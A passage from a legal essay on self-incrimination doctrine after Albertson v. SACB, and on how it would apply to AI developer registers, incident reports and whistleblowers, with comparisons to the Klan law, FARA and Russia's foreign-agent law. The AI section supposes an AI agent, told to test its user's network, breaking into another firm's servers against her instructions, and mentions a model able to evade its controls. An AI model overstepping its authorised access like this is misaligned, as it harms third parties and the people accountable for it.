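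Brennan gave two reasons for treating Albertson and Proctor differently from Sullivan. First, Sullivan had not raised his objection when the return was due, so excusing him would have made him the judge of his own claim. Albertson and Proctor had put theirs to the Board, which could have ruled on it. Second, most of a tax return is harmless, so Sullivan could have given his name, address and number of children without admitting anything about his whisky business. A Party member could not safely give even his name, because only members of a Communist-action organisation had to file the form.

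Brennan then stated the test for which the case is best known, comparing the registration forms with tax returns. Everyone with enough income has to file a tax return, and its questions are neutral on their face. The registration forms were aimed at "a highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", and their questions came in "an area permeated with criminal statutes", where answering any of them might mean admitting a crucial element of a crime.

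Both parts of the test matter. A law requiring every dentist to register is selective, but it incriminates no one because practising dentistry is not a crime. A tax return can reveal a crime, but the government requires returns from the general public. Brennan did not say how selective a law had to be, or how many criminal statutes had to apply to the same area of activity. He did not need to, because the registration requirement for Party members in 1965 clearly met both parts of the test.

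### The gap in section 4(f)

Congress tried to deal with the problem of self-incrimination in section 4(f), which barred prosecutors from using the fact of a person's registration as evidence against him.

The Court measured section 4(f) against *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), which allowed the government to compel an incriminating answer only if it gave the person "absolute immunity" from prosecution for the offence concerned. The section failed in two ways. It did not protect the information on form IS-52 at all, so a prosecutor could have shown a jury the member's list of offices. And although it kept the signed IS-52a from the jury, it did not stop investigators from using the form as a lead.

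If Proctor had signed the registration form, an FBI agent could have taken his address from it, interviewed his neighbours and found two people who had heard him urge revolution at a meeting. Their evidence could have helped convict him even if nobody mentioned the form in court.

The government replied that the admission gave it no new information, since the Board had already found that each man was a member. This argument has some force, because the procedure did require proof of membership first. But Brennan refused to make the privilege depend on how much officials already knew, which a court could not reliably measure. He also doubted that the information was useless to a government that threatened such heavy penalties for withholding it.

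Congress could have given members full immunity, but under the 1892 rule, a Party leader could then have protected himself from a Smith Act prosecution by registering. Immunity would have most benefited the people Congress most wanted to punish.

Justice Tom Clark noted in a concurring opinion that he had raised this problem 17 years earlier. As Attorney General in 1948, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a forerunner of the Act might compel self-incrimination and that no organisation would register voluntarily. That bill did not even require members to register themselves. Several members of Congress raised the same objection in 1950. Senator Herbert Lehman of New York said that registering Communists and jailing them for being Communists in the same bill was "a parody on legislation".

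### What the Court left undecided

Albertson and Proctor had also argued that registration served no legitimate purpose and violated the First Amendment. They said that being unable to dispute the Board's 1953 finding about the Party made the orders against them a bill of attainder and denied them due process. They also objected that the Board had decided their cases without a grand jury or a trial jury. The Court did not rule on any of these arguments. Only Black, concurring, said he would also have relied on the broader objections in his 1961 dissent.

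The decision therefore stopped the government from forcing Communists to register themselves, but not from publishing its own list of them. It did not decide whether the Party could be punished as an organisation for refusing to register, a question already before the lower courts.

### Nobody to sign for the Party

On 10 November 1961, nine days before its deadline, the Party told the Attorney General by letter that its officers claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. The letter bore the Party's seal but no signature, because an officer who signed it would have identified himself. The Attorney General rejected the claim by telegram. On 1 December a grand jury indicted the Party on twelve counts, one for each day it failed to register from 20 to 30 November and one for not filing the accompanying statement.

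At the trial, the government's only witness described a press conference at which the Party leader Gus Hall had said the Party would not comply. The Party called no witnesses. The jury convicted it on every count, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of $120,000.

In *The Communist Party of the United States of America v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit reversed the conviction in December 1963. Chief Judge David Bazelon reasoned that someone had to sign for the Party and that its officers had a right to refuse. The Justice Department's rules also allowed an employee, lawyer or other authorised person to sign. A court would usually assume that an organisation could find someone to do so, but Bazelon required the government to prove that a willing person existed, because any close connection with the Party could expose the signer to prosecution.

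He compared the Party with a man the government had ordered to leave the United States. In 1958 the Supreme Court had reversed that man's conviction for staying, because prosecutors had not shown that any other country would take him.

The government tried again, obtaining a second indictment in February 1965 that covered eleven later days. It also produced two volunteers who said they would sign the forms if someone gave them the necessary information. Both were paid FBI informers who had belonged to the Party since 1953. The jury convicted the Party on 23 counts, and the fines came to $230,000.

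The D.C. Circuit overturned this conviction too, in *The Communist Party of the United States of America v. United States* (1967). Judge Carl McGowan pointed out that the informers did not have the membership list. Only an officer or member with access to the list could supply it, and after *Albertson* the government could not force such a person to incriminate himself.

McGowan still had to address the usual rule, important for companies, that an organisation has no privilege against self-incrimination of its own. He held that fining the Party would punish its members collectively for using a right that each of them had individually. He gave weight to their having come together for political purposes, which the First Amendment protects. In his view, Congress could regulate the Party through disclosure or criminal law, but could not make the Party disclose its members while other laws exposed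 them to prosecution.

Judge Prettyman agreed with the result for a narrower reason, which did not rely on any right of the Party's. He reasoned that because the Party was an unincorporated group, a fine on it was a fine on its members, and the government was using the threat of that fine to make some of them hand over an incriminating list. Handing the list to a volunteer who would pass it to the government made no difference.

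Scales was the only person who ever went to prison under the Smith Act's membership clause. But if McGowan was right, the threat of similar prosecutions helped make the registration law unenforceable against the whole Party.

### The Board writes its own list

Ten months later, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-237* (1968), approved on 2 January, repealed the sections that required organisations and members to register. It added a finding that recent court decisions had made it necessary to achieve the Act's purposes by other means.

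Under the new procedure, the Attorney General could ask the Board to determine that an organisation was Communist or that a person belonged to a Communist-action organisation. Once the order was final, the Board put the name and address on a public record without requiring anyone to confess to anything. The Board could still compel witnesses to testify, but the law now gave them full immunity for what they said, which section 4(f) had not done for people who registered. Congress also ordered the Board to convert its existing registration orders, so the Board added the Party to the public record without a new hearing.

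Congress paid less attention to the courts in other parts of the law. It re-enacted the ban on defence jobs for members of Communist-action organisations about three weeks after the Supreme Court had struck it down in *Robel*.

By this time the Board had so little to do that Congress voted to close it on 30 June 1969 unless it received a new case and held a hearing before the end of 1968. The Attorney General brought cases against a few individuals, and the Board survived.

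Simon Boorda, Robert Archuleta and Wayne Holley took their cases to the D.C. Circuit. They did not contest the finding that they were Communist Party members, but argued that the government could not publish that finding without showing that they shared the Party's illegal aims. In *Boorda v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1969), Judge Bazelon agreed. He reasoned that some members might want a violent revolution, but others might have joined for the Party's lawful activities, and the First Amendment protected those members.

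In 1961, however, the Supreme Court had upheld the demand for the Party's entire membership list. Bazelon answered that the Party could not reasonably have sorted its innocent members from its guilty ones when it filed a list, whereas the Board was now examining people one at a time and could ask what each person intended. He concluded that the public had no legitimate interest in learning the names of the innocent.

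Bazelon's reasoning on harm was less well supported, because the three men had offered no direct evidence that anyone would harass them if the Board published their names. He relied partly on what the Supreme Court had conceded in 1961 about public hostility to listed Communists. In April 1970 the Court declined to review his decision.

After the ruling, the Board could still list organisations but not, in practice, ordinary members. In July 1971 President Richard Nixon tried to give it more work by ordering it to hold hearings on groups for the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations, which dated from the 1940s. SNAC says that Nixon abolished the Board by executive order, but this order was meant to expand its role. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina and others in Congress objected that a president could not expand the agency's powers alone, and they tried to cut off its funding.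 According to SNAC, no individual or organisation had registered by the time the Board closed in 1973.

Most of the other provisions stayed in force for another 20 years. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, Congress repealed the remaining sections on the Board, the bans on jobs and passports, and the original findings in December 1993. It kept the conduct-based ban on federal employees passing classified information to foreign agents.

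### Gamblers and owners of sawn-off shotguns

On 29 January 1968, four weeks after Congress repealed the registration sections, the Supreme Court applied *Albertson* to a case unrelated to politics. In *Marchetti v. United States*, the government had prosecuted James Marchetti over a federal tax that required professional gamblers to register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and pay $50 a year. Nearly every state prohibited most gambling, and the IRS made its list of registered gamblers available to state prosecutors.

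The Court had upheld this system in the 1950s, reasoning that a gambler registered only for bets he had yet to take and so did not confess to any past crime. The D.C. Circuit had noted in 1967 that the justices were about to reconsider those decisions in light of *Albertson*. Justice John Marshall Harlan now rejected the earlier reasoning, because a man who registers as a professional gambler has probably gambled before, and registering draws police attention to what he does next. Harlan held that gamblers, like Communists, were a selective group whom the law treated as suspected criminals.

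*Grosso v. United States*, decided the same day, extended the ruling to a separate 10% tax on bets. A gambler could hardly file a return for this tax without admitting that he had taken bets.

*Haynes v. United States* concerned weapons such as sawn-off shotguns and machine guns. The National Firearms Act required owners to register them unless they had obtained them in compliance with the Act's other rules, so the duty fell mainly on people who had broken the law to get their guns. Bazelon had used the same comparison in the Party's first appeal, citing a 1962 decision against the firearms rule. Chief Justice Warren was the only dissenter in the three cases.

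The three decisions gave a person who properly claimed the privilege a complete defence to prosecution for not registering or not paying, but they did not strike down the tax or the gun law as a whole. The government could still tax gambling, and Congress could still try to write a registration rule that did not require people to incriminate themselves.

Congress kept the firearms register but changed its rules later in 1968. The new law required the maker, importer or seller, rather than the recipient, to register the weapon. It also barred prosecutors from using the filing, directly or indirectly, as evidence of an offence committed earlier or at the same time. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

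## Whether the privilege against self-incrimination would protect AI companies and their staff

*Albertson* stopped the government from making Communists register themselves. It would matter for a compulsory register of AI developers mainly if a legislature made some kinds of AI development a crime and then ordered the people doing it to register. The privilege against self-incrimination protects people only from helping to convict themselves of a crime, and training a large model is not a crime. The privilege also belongs only to human beings, and the companies that train frontier models are corporations or similar businesses.

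### Corporations have no privilege

The Supreme Court first denied the privilege to corporations in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). An officer named Hale refused to give his company's papers to a grand jury in an antitrust investigation. He had immunity, so he claimed the privilege for the company. The Court answered that a corporation exists only because a state has created it, and that the state may therefore inspect its books.

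Five years later, in *Wilson v. United States*, the Court held that a company president had to hand over the company's books even if they would incriminate him. It extended the rule to trade unions in 1944 and to a three-partner law firm in 1974. The Justice Department (2019), in a brief about grand jury subpoenas, cited a district court that had applied the rule to limited liability companies.

The rule covers even a company that one man runs alone. Randy Braswell did business in his own name until 1980, when he formed a corporation, and he added a second the next year. His wife and mother were directors but had no say in the business. When a grand jury demanded the companies' records, Braswell argued that handing them over would be a kind of testimony, because he would be admitting that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine.

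The Supreme Court ruled against him 5 to 4 in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that Braswell could have made this argument if he had still been trading in his own name. But Braswell now held the records as his companies' agent, so handing them over was the companies' act, and companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

Rehnquist added that prosecutors could not tell a jury that Braswell himself had delivered the records. They could say that his company had, and the jury could infer from his position that he knew what was in them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, replied that Braswell would not need this protection unless producing the records did incriminate him. Kennedy would have let him claim the privilege, and the government could then have obtained the records by granting him limited immunity.

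### Why the Communist Party escaped

The Communist Party was a collective body too, yet in 1967 the D.C. Circuit overturned its conviction for failing to register, because the government could not force any member to supply the membership list. Judge Carl McGowan contrasted the Party with a company, which a court can fairly punish for withholding its records because the court can also order the company's officers to produce them.

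McGowan also considered why organisations lack the privilege. In the 1944 union case, the Supreme Court had asked whether an organisation was too "impersonal" to represent its members' private interests. McGowan thought that people who buy shares or join a union pursue a shared economic purpose, and that the government could not regulate business if companies could keep their books secret. But he thought a person's political beliefs remain his own even after he joins a party.

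Some of this reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Braswell*. Rehnquist repeated the Court's 1974 remark that the "impersonal" test was "not particularly helpful" in most cases. He also held that an officer who keeps an organisation's records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that this would incriminate him. If the Party had a written membership list today, a court might well order its keeper to hand it over.

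But *Braswell* concerned a subpoena for existing business records, and Rehnquist did not discuss *Albertson* or the 1967 decision. He also kept an older rule that the government cannot make the keeper of an organisation's records incriminate himself by spoken testimony. Signing a statement that one belongs to a criminal organisation is closer to testimony than handing over a ledger is. The Party would therefore probably still win if its members faced prosecution, though a court might prefer Judge Prettyman's narrower reasoning, which relied only on the members' own rights.

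An AI company could not use either judge's argument. McGowan expressly distinguished business corporations, and OpenAI could easily find a lawyer to sign a registration form without incriminating themselves. Volunteers who publish AI models because they oppose corporate control of the technology could more plausibly compare themselves to the Party, but they would still lose unless signing the form exposed a member to a real risk of prosecution.

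### Records that the law requires people to keep

The government can sometimes demand incriminating records from an individual as well. In September 1944 federal price officials subpoenaed a month's sales records from a fruit and vegetable wholesaler named Shapiro. Wartime rules required him to keep them, and he traded under a government licence. He said officials had used a customer's name from the records to find evidence of "tie-in" sales, in which a seller makes customers buy one product to get another. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, because the privilege did not cover records that a valid regulation required him to keep.

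Without limits, this rule would let a legislature abolish the privilege by requiring people to keep records of their crimes. The Supreme Court set limits in *Grosso*, one of the 1968 gambling cases. The government's purpose must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind the person customarily keeps, and they must have a public character. The Court refused to apply the rule to a tax aimed almost entirely at illegal gamblers.

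The required-records exception to the privilege would probably cover a log of the computing used in a training run, because developers keep such logs anyway and a state needs the figure to apply its threshold of 10^26 operations. The exception would not cover a compulsory record of the laws a developer thought she had broken.

### The driver who did not stop

*California v. Byers* (1971) is the closest precedent for a duty to report AI incidents. California required any driver involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give his name and address. Byers was charged with breaking this law after he overtook another car too closely and caused an accident in August 1966. Unsafe overtaking was also an offence, so stopping and identifying himself would have helped the police to prosecute him.

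The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the reporting law did not violate the privilege, but no opinion had a majority. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for four justices, stressed that the law covered millions of drivers and that having an accident is not usually a crime. He thought the law's purpose was to make drivers pay for the damage they caused, and that a name and address were neutral facts.

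Justice John Marshall Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, accepted that Byers faced a real risk of incriminating himself. He thought courts should also weigh the government's non-criminal purpose, its need to rely on people reporting themselves, and how much they had to reveal. California required so little information that the police would still have had to prove the traffic offence. Harlan contrasted this with the gambling taxes, which he compared to a law making robbers register to pay tax on their robberies.

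Burger's point about numbers does not help an AI register. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under California's law in January 2026. A group of two is selective, but the U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Albertson* also depended on the group being suspected of crime, and having few competitors does not make a company that sells lawful software a suspect.

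### A company that names its owners

Suppose New York requires a private AI company to report that an investor owns 6% of it. The company has no privilege against self-incrimination, and the officer who signs the form admits no crime. The report could incriminate the investor, perhaps because he has hidden the shares from the tax authorities. He still cannot object under the Fifth Amendment, because the government is getting the evidence from the company rather than forcing him to give it.

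The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model. This seems to include an individual working in his own name, who would have the privilege. But if California copied New York's form, the questions about addresses and co-owners would be about as neutral as those on the bootlegger's tax return in *Sullivan*, so he would have to file the form and could object only to particular questions that might incriminate him.

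### An engineer who reports a break-in

The case is harder when an engineer asks an AI agent to test her employer's network but the agent breaks into another firm's servers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. If the agent acted against her instructions, she probably lacked the necessary intent. Prosecutors might disagree if a colleague had warned her what the agent would do and she had removed its safeguards anyway.

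California's law requires the developer, not her, to report, and the report need not say who was responsible. If the break-in counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have to report it even at the risk of being prosecuted. It could have a lawyer who was not involved in the test sign the report.

If a grand jury demanded the engineer's logs while she was keeping them for the company, she would have to hand them over under *Braswell*. If she had left the company and taken copies with her, whether she had to hand them over might depend on where she lived. *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025), an article in the *Florida Law Review*, describes a split among the federal appeals courts over whether the *Braswell* rule applies to former employees. The appeals court that covers New York has let former employees claim the privilege.

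If a legislature instead required the responsible engineer to sign a personal account, the government could rely much less on *Braswell*, because she would be giving new testimony. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a union official could refuse to say where missing union records were, and in *Albertson* it treated a written admission like a spoken one. So the engineer could probably refuse to answer at least some of the questions.

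Under Harlan's approach in *Byers*, an AI company employee might have to report that an agent had entered a particular firm's servers on 3 May, and to give her own contact details. The purpose would be to warn the victim and fix the fault, and she might be the only person who knew of the intrusion. But if the form asked what she had told the agent to do and whether she had expected a break-in, her answers could give prosecutors the proof of intent they needed, so she would have a strong claim to leave those questions blank.

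### A lone developer with a prohibited model

Suppose Congress makes it a crime to train a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and requires anyone who has trained one to register as its maker. A man who trained such a model in his own name, rather than through a company, would have to register himself. Since only people who have committed the crime must register, he would be admitting the main fact that prosecutors had to prove.

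This law would fail the *Albertson* test, and the *Grosso* limits would prevent the government from relying on the required-records rule. If the person required to register claimed the privilege, the courts would not let the government punish him for failing to register. The government could still prosecute him for training the model if it found its own evidence.

He would be in a weaker position if he had set up a company, as Braswell did. His best remaining argument would rest on a question Rehnquist left open in a footnote, which is whether the rule applies to a company's only employee and officer. A jury would know that only he could have produced the company's records, so hiding his role would not protect him.

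Congress has already had to rewrite one registration law because of the privilege. ATF's *National Firearms Act*, a history by the federal firearms agency, states that the *Haynes* decision of 1968 left the original firearms law "virtually unenforceable". Under the rewritten law, a person with an unregistered weapon cannot register it, and possessing it is the crime. In *United States v. Coleman* (1971), a man charged with having an unregistered petrol bomb argued that registering it would have exposed him to prosecution under Alabama law. The court rejected the argument, citing the *Freed* decision from earlier that year.

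An AI law could follow the same pattern by requiring developers to register a model before training it and making it a crime to possess an unregistered one. Developers who ignored this law could not claim that registering would have incriminated them, because they could have registered before committing any crime. They also could not refuse to register on the ground that they might later commit a crime with the model, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Freed* that the privilege does not protect "a career of crime about to be launched".

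That would leave the people who already had such a model when the law passed. In 1968 Congress gave owners of unregistered weapons a month's amnesty to register them. An AI amnesty would be harder to check, since a person could surrender one copy of a model's weights and keep another.

### When the law makes development a crime

California enforces its frontier AI law with civil fines. Training a large model is not a crime, so an incident report does not incriminate a company merely by showing that it trained one. Both facts help to keep the reports within the "essentially noncriminal and regulatory" field that the Court contrasted with Communist registration. Criminal laws on fraud and computer misuse apply to AI companies, but also to other businesses.

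A legislature that outlawed some AI development while relying on individual developers to report it would repeat the mistake McGowan saw in Congress's treatment of the Communist Party.

The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully disobey an emergency order restricting a model. Suppose Congress also made every engineer certify each week whether she had worked on the restricted model. An engineer who had worked on it could claim the privilege, because a truthful answer would help to convict her. Congress could still require her employer to certify which models it was training, since the employer could not claim the privilege. But engineers who feared prison would be less willing to tell their employer what they had done, so its certificates would become less reliable.

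### Immunity for what a report reveals

A legislature could meet the self-incrimination objection by granting immunity. The Supreme Court had demanded complete immunity in *Albertson*, but in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) it accepted a narrower kind, called use immunity. Under it, prosecutors may not use a person's compelled statement, or anything they learn from it, against her. They may still prosecute her if they prove that all their evidence came from an independent source. The federal immunity statute, quoted in the Justice Department's *Derivative Use Immunity*, also lets them prosecute a witness for lying.

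The limited protection in section 4(f) of the 1950 Act would fail even this easier test, because it let investigators follow up leads from the registration form. Congress could have overcome the Fifth Amendment objection by granting use immunity that also covered evidence found through those leads. Prosecutors could still have charged Party leaders who registered, using independent evidence.

If the engineer reports the break-in under a law that gives her use immunity, prosecutors can still use server records that the victim gave the FBI before her report, since they can easily show where the records came from. But if nobody knew of the break-in until she reported it, almost everything investigators find afterwards may be traceable to her report. Immunity would therefore make prosecution hardest in the cases where the report was most useful. Harlan had this worry about drivers in *Byers*,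 and Rehnquist gave it as a reason for not relying on immunity in *Braswell*.

Giving staff immunity for what they disclose in AI incident reports would probably be acceptable, because the company would remain liable. Rehnquist pointed out that the government may freely use an immunised officer's evidence against the corporation. A state could fine a developer based on its engineer's account without using that account against her. Federal prosecutors couldn't use it against her in a computer-crime case either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that they may not use incriminating testimony that a state has compelled under a grant of immunity. California already restricts the use of the reports that drivers must file after an accident that injures or kills someone.

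### A list of AI employees

If a legislature required AI companies to list their staff, the privilege would give employees almost no protection. The company would have to supply the names, and an employee could not use the privilege to block evidence from someone else. Even a law that made engineers register individually would probably not violate the Fifth Amendment, because working for Anthropic is not a crime. Engineers would have a claim like Albertson's only if their work became criminal. Otherwise they would have to rely on other arguments, such as privacy, or challenge any penalties the law attached to being listed.

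American employers already report new hires to state agencies, so officials can find out who works for an AI company. A special register would also list who works on frontier models or has access to the weights. A regulator could use the register to check that the company had vetted those people, but a foreign intelligence service that stole it would know whom to bribe. Each company could instead keep its own list and show it to inspectors on request, which would allow the same check without putting every company's staff in one government database.

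### Whistleblowers in California

California relies instead on employees who choose to speak. Its AI law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. LawAI explains that the state's general whistleblower law also protects any other employee who reports a breach of the AI law, such as a misleading safety statement.

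Large developers must also let these safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. A researcher who discovers that her company skipped a test it promised to run can raise this internally without giving her name. If nothing happens, she can go to the attorney general, so the state can learn about the missing test without having a list of researchers.

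Anonymity gives limited protection on a team of six, because a manager may guess who complained. LawAI points out that anyone eligible to use the internal channel may do so in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee whose worry is honest but poorly supported could therefore be identified and have no protection under this law. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of the AI law, though an employee can also sue.

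The law does not cover contractors. Amendments removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. An outside tester may be the first to see that a model can evade its controls, but she would have less protection than an employee who read her report.

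Whistleblower protection also does not prevent prosecution. If the engineer behind the break-in volunteered that she had ignored a warning, the privilege would not cover that statement, because nobody had compelled her to make it. The person who knows most about an incident may therefore have the most reason to keep quiet. California could extend use immunity to people who promptly report their own part in an incident, while keeping the power to fine the company.

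## How registration laws gain new penalties over time

New York's register of AI developers will not take any rights away from the companies on it, but a later legislature could penalise being listed by adding a single sentence to the law. The 1950 Act is a poor test of whether this tends to happen, because Congress included its penalties from the start. Three other laws began as disclosure requirements. A New York law of 1923 aimed at the Ku Klux Klan seems to have gained no further penalties, and the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) has gained a few. Russia's foreign-agent law of 2012 has gained many, including bans on registered people holding public office, teaching in state schools or organising demonstrations.

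### New York's law against the Klan

The New York law was known as the Walker law after its sponsor, state senator Jimmy Walker. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York ex rel. Bryant v. Zimmerman et al* (1928) reproduces its text. The law covered any membership corporation, and any unincorporated association with at least 20 members, that required an oath to join. It exempted labour unions and the orders named in another statute, including the Freemasons, the Odd Fellows and the Knights of Columbus. Any other oath-bound society had 30 days to file a sworn copy of its constitution, rules and oath with the secretary of state, along with lists of its officers and members.

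The society then had to report new members every six months. If it resolved to support or oppose a bill or a candidate, it had to file the resolution within ten days. Any leaflet or other material it sent to outsiders had to carry its officers' names and addresses.

A society that broke the law faced a fine of $1,000 to $10,000. Anyone who joined it, stayed in it or went to a meeting, knowing that it had not filed, committed a misdemeanour. A Buffalo grocer who belonged to the Klan could therefore escape prosecution if the Klan filed its membership list, whereas registration under the 1950 Act would have taken rights away from him.

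The Klan did not file, and the state charged George Bryant, a Buffalo member, with remaining a member and attending its meetings. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1928. Justice Willis Van Devanter wrote for the Court that a state was entitled to know the purpose and membership of the associations it protected, and that requiring them to disclose this would deter them from breaking the law.

Bryant mainly argued that the exemptions discriminated against the Klan. Van Devanter replied that a legislature could single out the groups that experience had shown to be dangerous. He wrote that the Klan used secrecy as a cover for intimidation, while the exempt orders had no record of doing so. The state courts had treated the Klan's conduct as "common knowledge". Justice James McReynolds, who thought the Court had no jurisdiction, pointed out that nobody had produced evidence about the purpose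 of Bryant's group or the oath its members took.

The ruling probably came too late to do the Klan much harm. In November 1928 the Jewish Daily Bulletin reported that observers expected it to have little effect, because the Klan had announced in July that it was no longer a secret organisation. Reporters who went to its Washington headquarters found the offices empty. The Klan had also collapsed in places without such a law. In Indiana, where it had about 250,000 members at its peak, it fell apart after a jury convicted its former leader of murder in 1925.

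Exposure does seem to have hurt the Klan in Buffalo, after someone stole the local membership list in 1924 and the city let people read it at police headquarters. The list did not come from a filing, but the episode suggests that publishing membership lists could have damaged the Klan elsewhere, if the state had been able to get them.

New York does not appear to have taken any further rights from societies that filed. Louisiana passed a similar law in 1924 with the Klan in mind, but in 1956 its attorney general used it to demand the NAACP's membership lists. He did not need to have the law changed, because its wording covered almost any social or charitable organisation. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld an order blocking him.

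### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda, especially from Nazi Germany. It covers people who do political, publicity or fundraising work in the United States at the order or request of a "foreign principal", or under its direction or control. The principal may be a government, political party, company or individual abroad. A public relations firm that runs a campaign for Saudi Arabia must register with the Justice Department, report on its work every six months and label the material it distributes.

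A firm that registers can carry on working. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) notes that the act does not prohibit any specific activity. Between 2001 and 2021, agents registered on behalf of principals in 219 countries, territories and regions. About 60% of the entries involved public relations, about 28% involved lobbying, and about 28% involved tourism promotion. For most of these registrants, filing is a routine part of doing business. Wilfully failing to register can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026).

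The government has also used FARA against political campaigners. In 1951 a grand jury indicted the Peace Information Center and five of its officers for not registering (FARA.us, 2026). The centre had campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, and its chairman was the writer W. E. B. Du Bois. It had already closed by the time the judge acquitted the defendants, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that the centre was acting for a foreign principal.

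Prosecutions later became rare. In a 2016 audit, DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's internal watchdog, found that the department had brought only seven criminal cases under the act since 1966, in which one case ended in a conviction at trial and two defendants pleaded guilty to violating the act.

The register also shrank, falling sharply in the 1990s after a peak of 916 active registrations in 1987. Officials suspected two causes: the filing fees the department introduced in 1993 and a 1995 law that let many lobbyists for foreign companies register as ordinary lobbyists instead. The department estimates that there are now about 366 registrants, or 40% of the peak, according to PolicyRisk's *Foreign Agent Supplemental Statement Form Revised*.

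Enforcement of FARA revived after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. New registrations by firms and other main registrants rose from 69 in 2016 to 102 in 2017, according to Holland & Knight's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Registration Increases*. In 2018 prosecutors charged more than twenty people and entities in cases involving FARA. The Department of Justice said this was more than in the previous 50 years combined.

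On her first day in office in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and she disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Responsible Statecraft's *Lobbyists win* called this an invitation to meddle secretly in American politics. Saul Ewing found that the government started no significant FARA prosecutions in 2025, though registrations held steady or increased.

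Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) shows that most of the existing cases continued. In November 2025 a judge sentenced the musician Pras Michel to 14 years in prison for his part in a secret foreign lobbying campaign. But prosecutors dropped the foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, citing Bondi's memo, and President Trump later pardoned him on the remaining counts.

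Trump also put the act to a new use in September 2025, when he told the FBI-led terrorism task forces to pursue FARA charges against non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties that they suspected of supporting "domestic terrorism". The law firm Saul Ewing knew of no such prosecution by May 2026. Still, an administration can redirect a disclosure law from paid lobbyists to political groups without Congress amending it.

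More recently, the Justice Department has planned new rules that should widen the exemptions corporations and law firms use most, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). But in September 2026 the department reminded the public that unregistered agents could still face criminal penalties. The law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes the reminder as a possible sign of more enforcement.

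### The few restrictions that FARA acquired

According to Barry's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), Congress has amended FARA twelve times, with the largest changes in 1966. That year it barred federal officials from acting as foreign agents, whether or not they registered, and barred agents from taking fees that depended on the success of their political work. Both rules restrict what people may do for a foreign client without denying anyone a passport or an ordinary job.

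Bodies other than Congress can also attach penalties to registration. In November 2017 the company that produced RT America, a television channel funded by the Russian government, registered under pressure from the Justice Department. The committee of journalists that accredits broadcasters in Congress then withdrew the channel's press credentials because the company had registered. RT could still broadcast, but its reporters lost their usual access to the Capitol.

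The act's vocabulary became milder over time. In 1995 Congress replaced "political propaganda", the phrase at issue in *Meese v. Keene*, with "informational materials".

Some states have passed stricter versions. Mayer Brown lists Texas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Arkansas and Oklahoma, whose laws mostly concern China, Russia and a few other countries. The Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026) reported that nobody had registered in the six months to 31 March 2026. Perhaps no one in Nebraska was working for those countries, or those who were did not register.

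### Russia's foreign-agent law

Russian officials defended their 2012 law by comparing it with FARA, but the Russian test was much looser. FARA requires some form of request, direction or control by the foreign principal, whereas the Russian law required only that an organisation receive foreign money and engage in "political activity". An environmental group that accepted a Swedish grant and criticised a nuclear power station could count as a foreign agent, even if the donor had never mentioned the power station.

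Hardly any organisation registered voluntarily. In 2014 Russia's parliament let the Ministry of Justice add organisations to the register without their consent, much as Congress had let the Subversive Activities Control Board write its own list in 1968. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024) describes most of the other changes.

| Year | Groups added | New duties and lost rights |
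|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Non-governmental organisations with foreign money and "political activity" | Registration, labels on publications, extra accounts and reports |
| 2014 | None | No say over being listed |
| 2017 | Foreign media organisations | The same duties as other listed organisations |
| 2019 | Individuals who received foreign money and helped make or share listed media's material | Labels on personal posts, reports on personal spending |
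| 2020 | Unregistered associations, and anyone with foreign money who engaged in politics or collected military information | Media had to state a listed person's status whenever they mentioned them |
| 2022 | Anyone "under foreign influence", even without foreign money | No public office, teaching of minors, organising of public events, state grants or public contracts |
| 2025 | None | No free access to some income, such as royalties and rent |

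In the two years after the 2020 change, the ministry listed more than a hundred individuals, including journalists, election monitors and lawyers. The register has since passed 1,000 entries, counting people and groups that the ministry later removed.

The 2022 law applied to everyone already on the register. A journalist whom the ministry had listed in 2021, when the consequences were mainly labels and reports, lost the right to teach children without any new decision about her. This is the clearest evidence that a register makes later penalties easier to impose, because the government had already identified the people it wanted to restrict.

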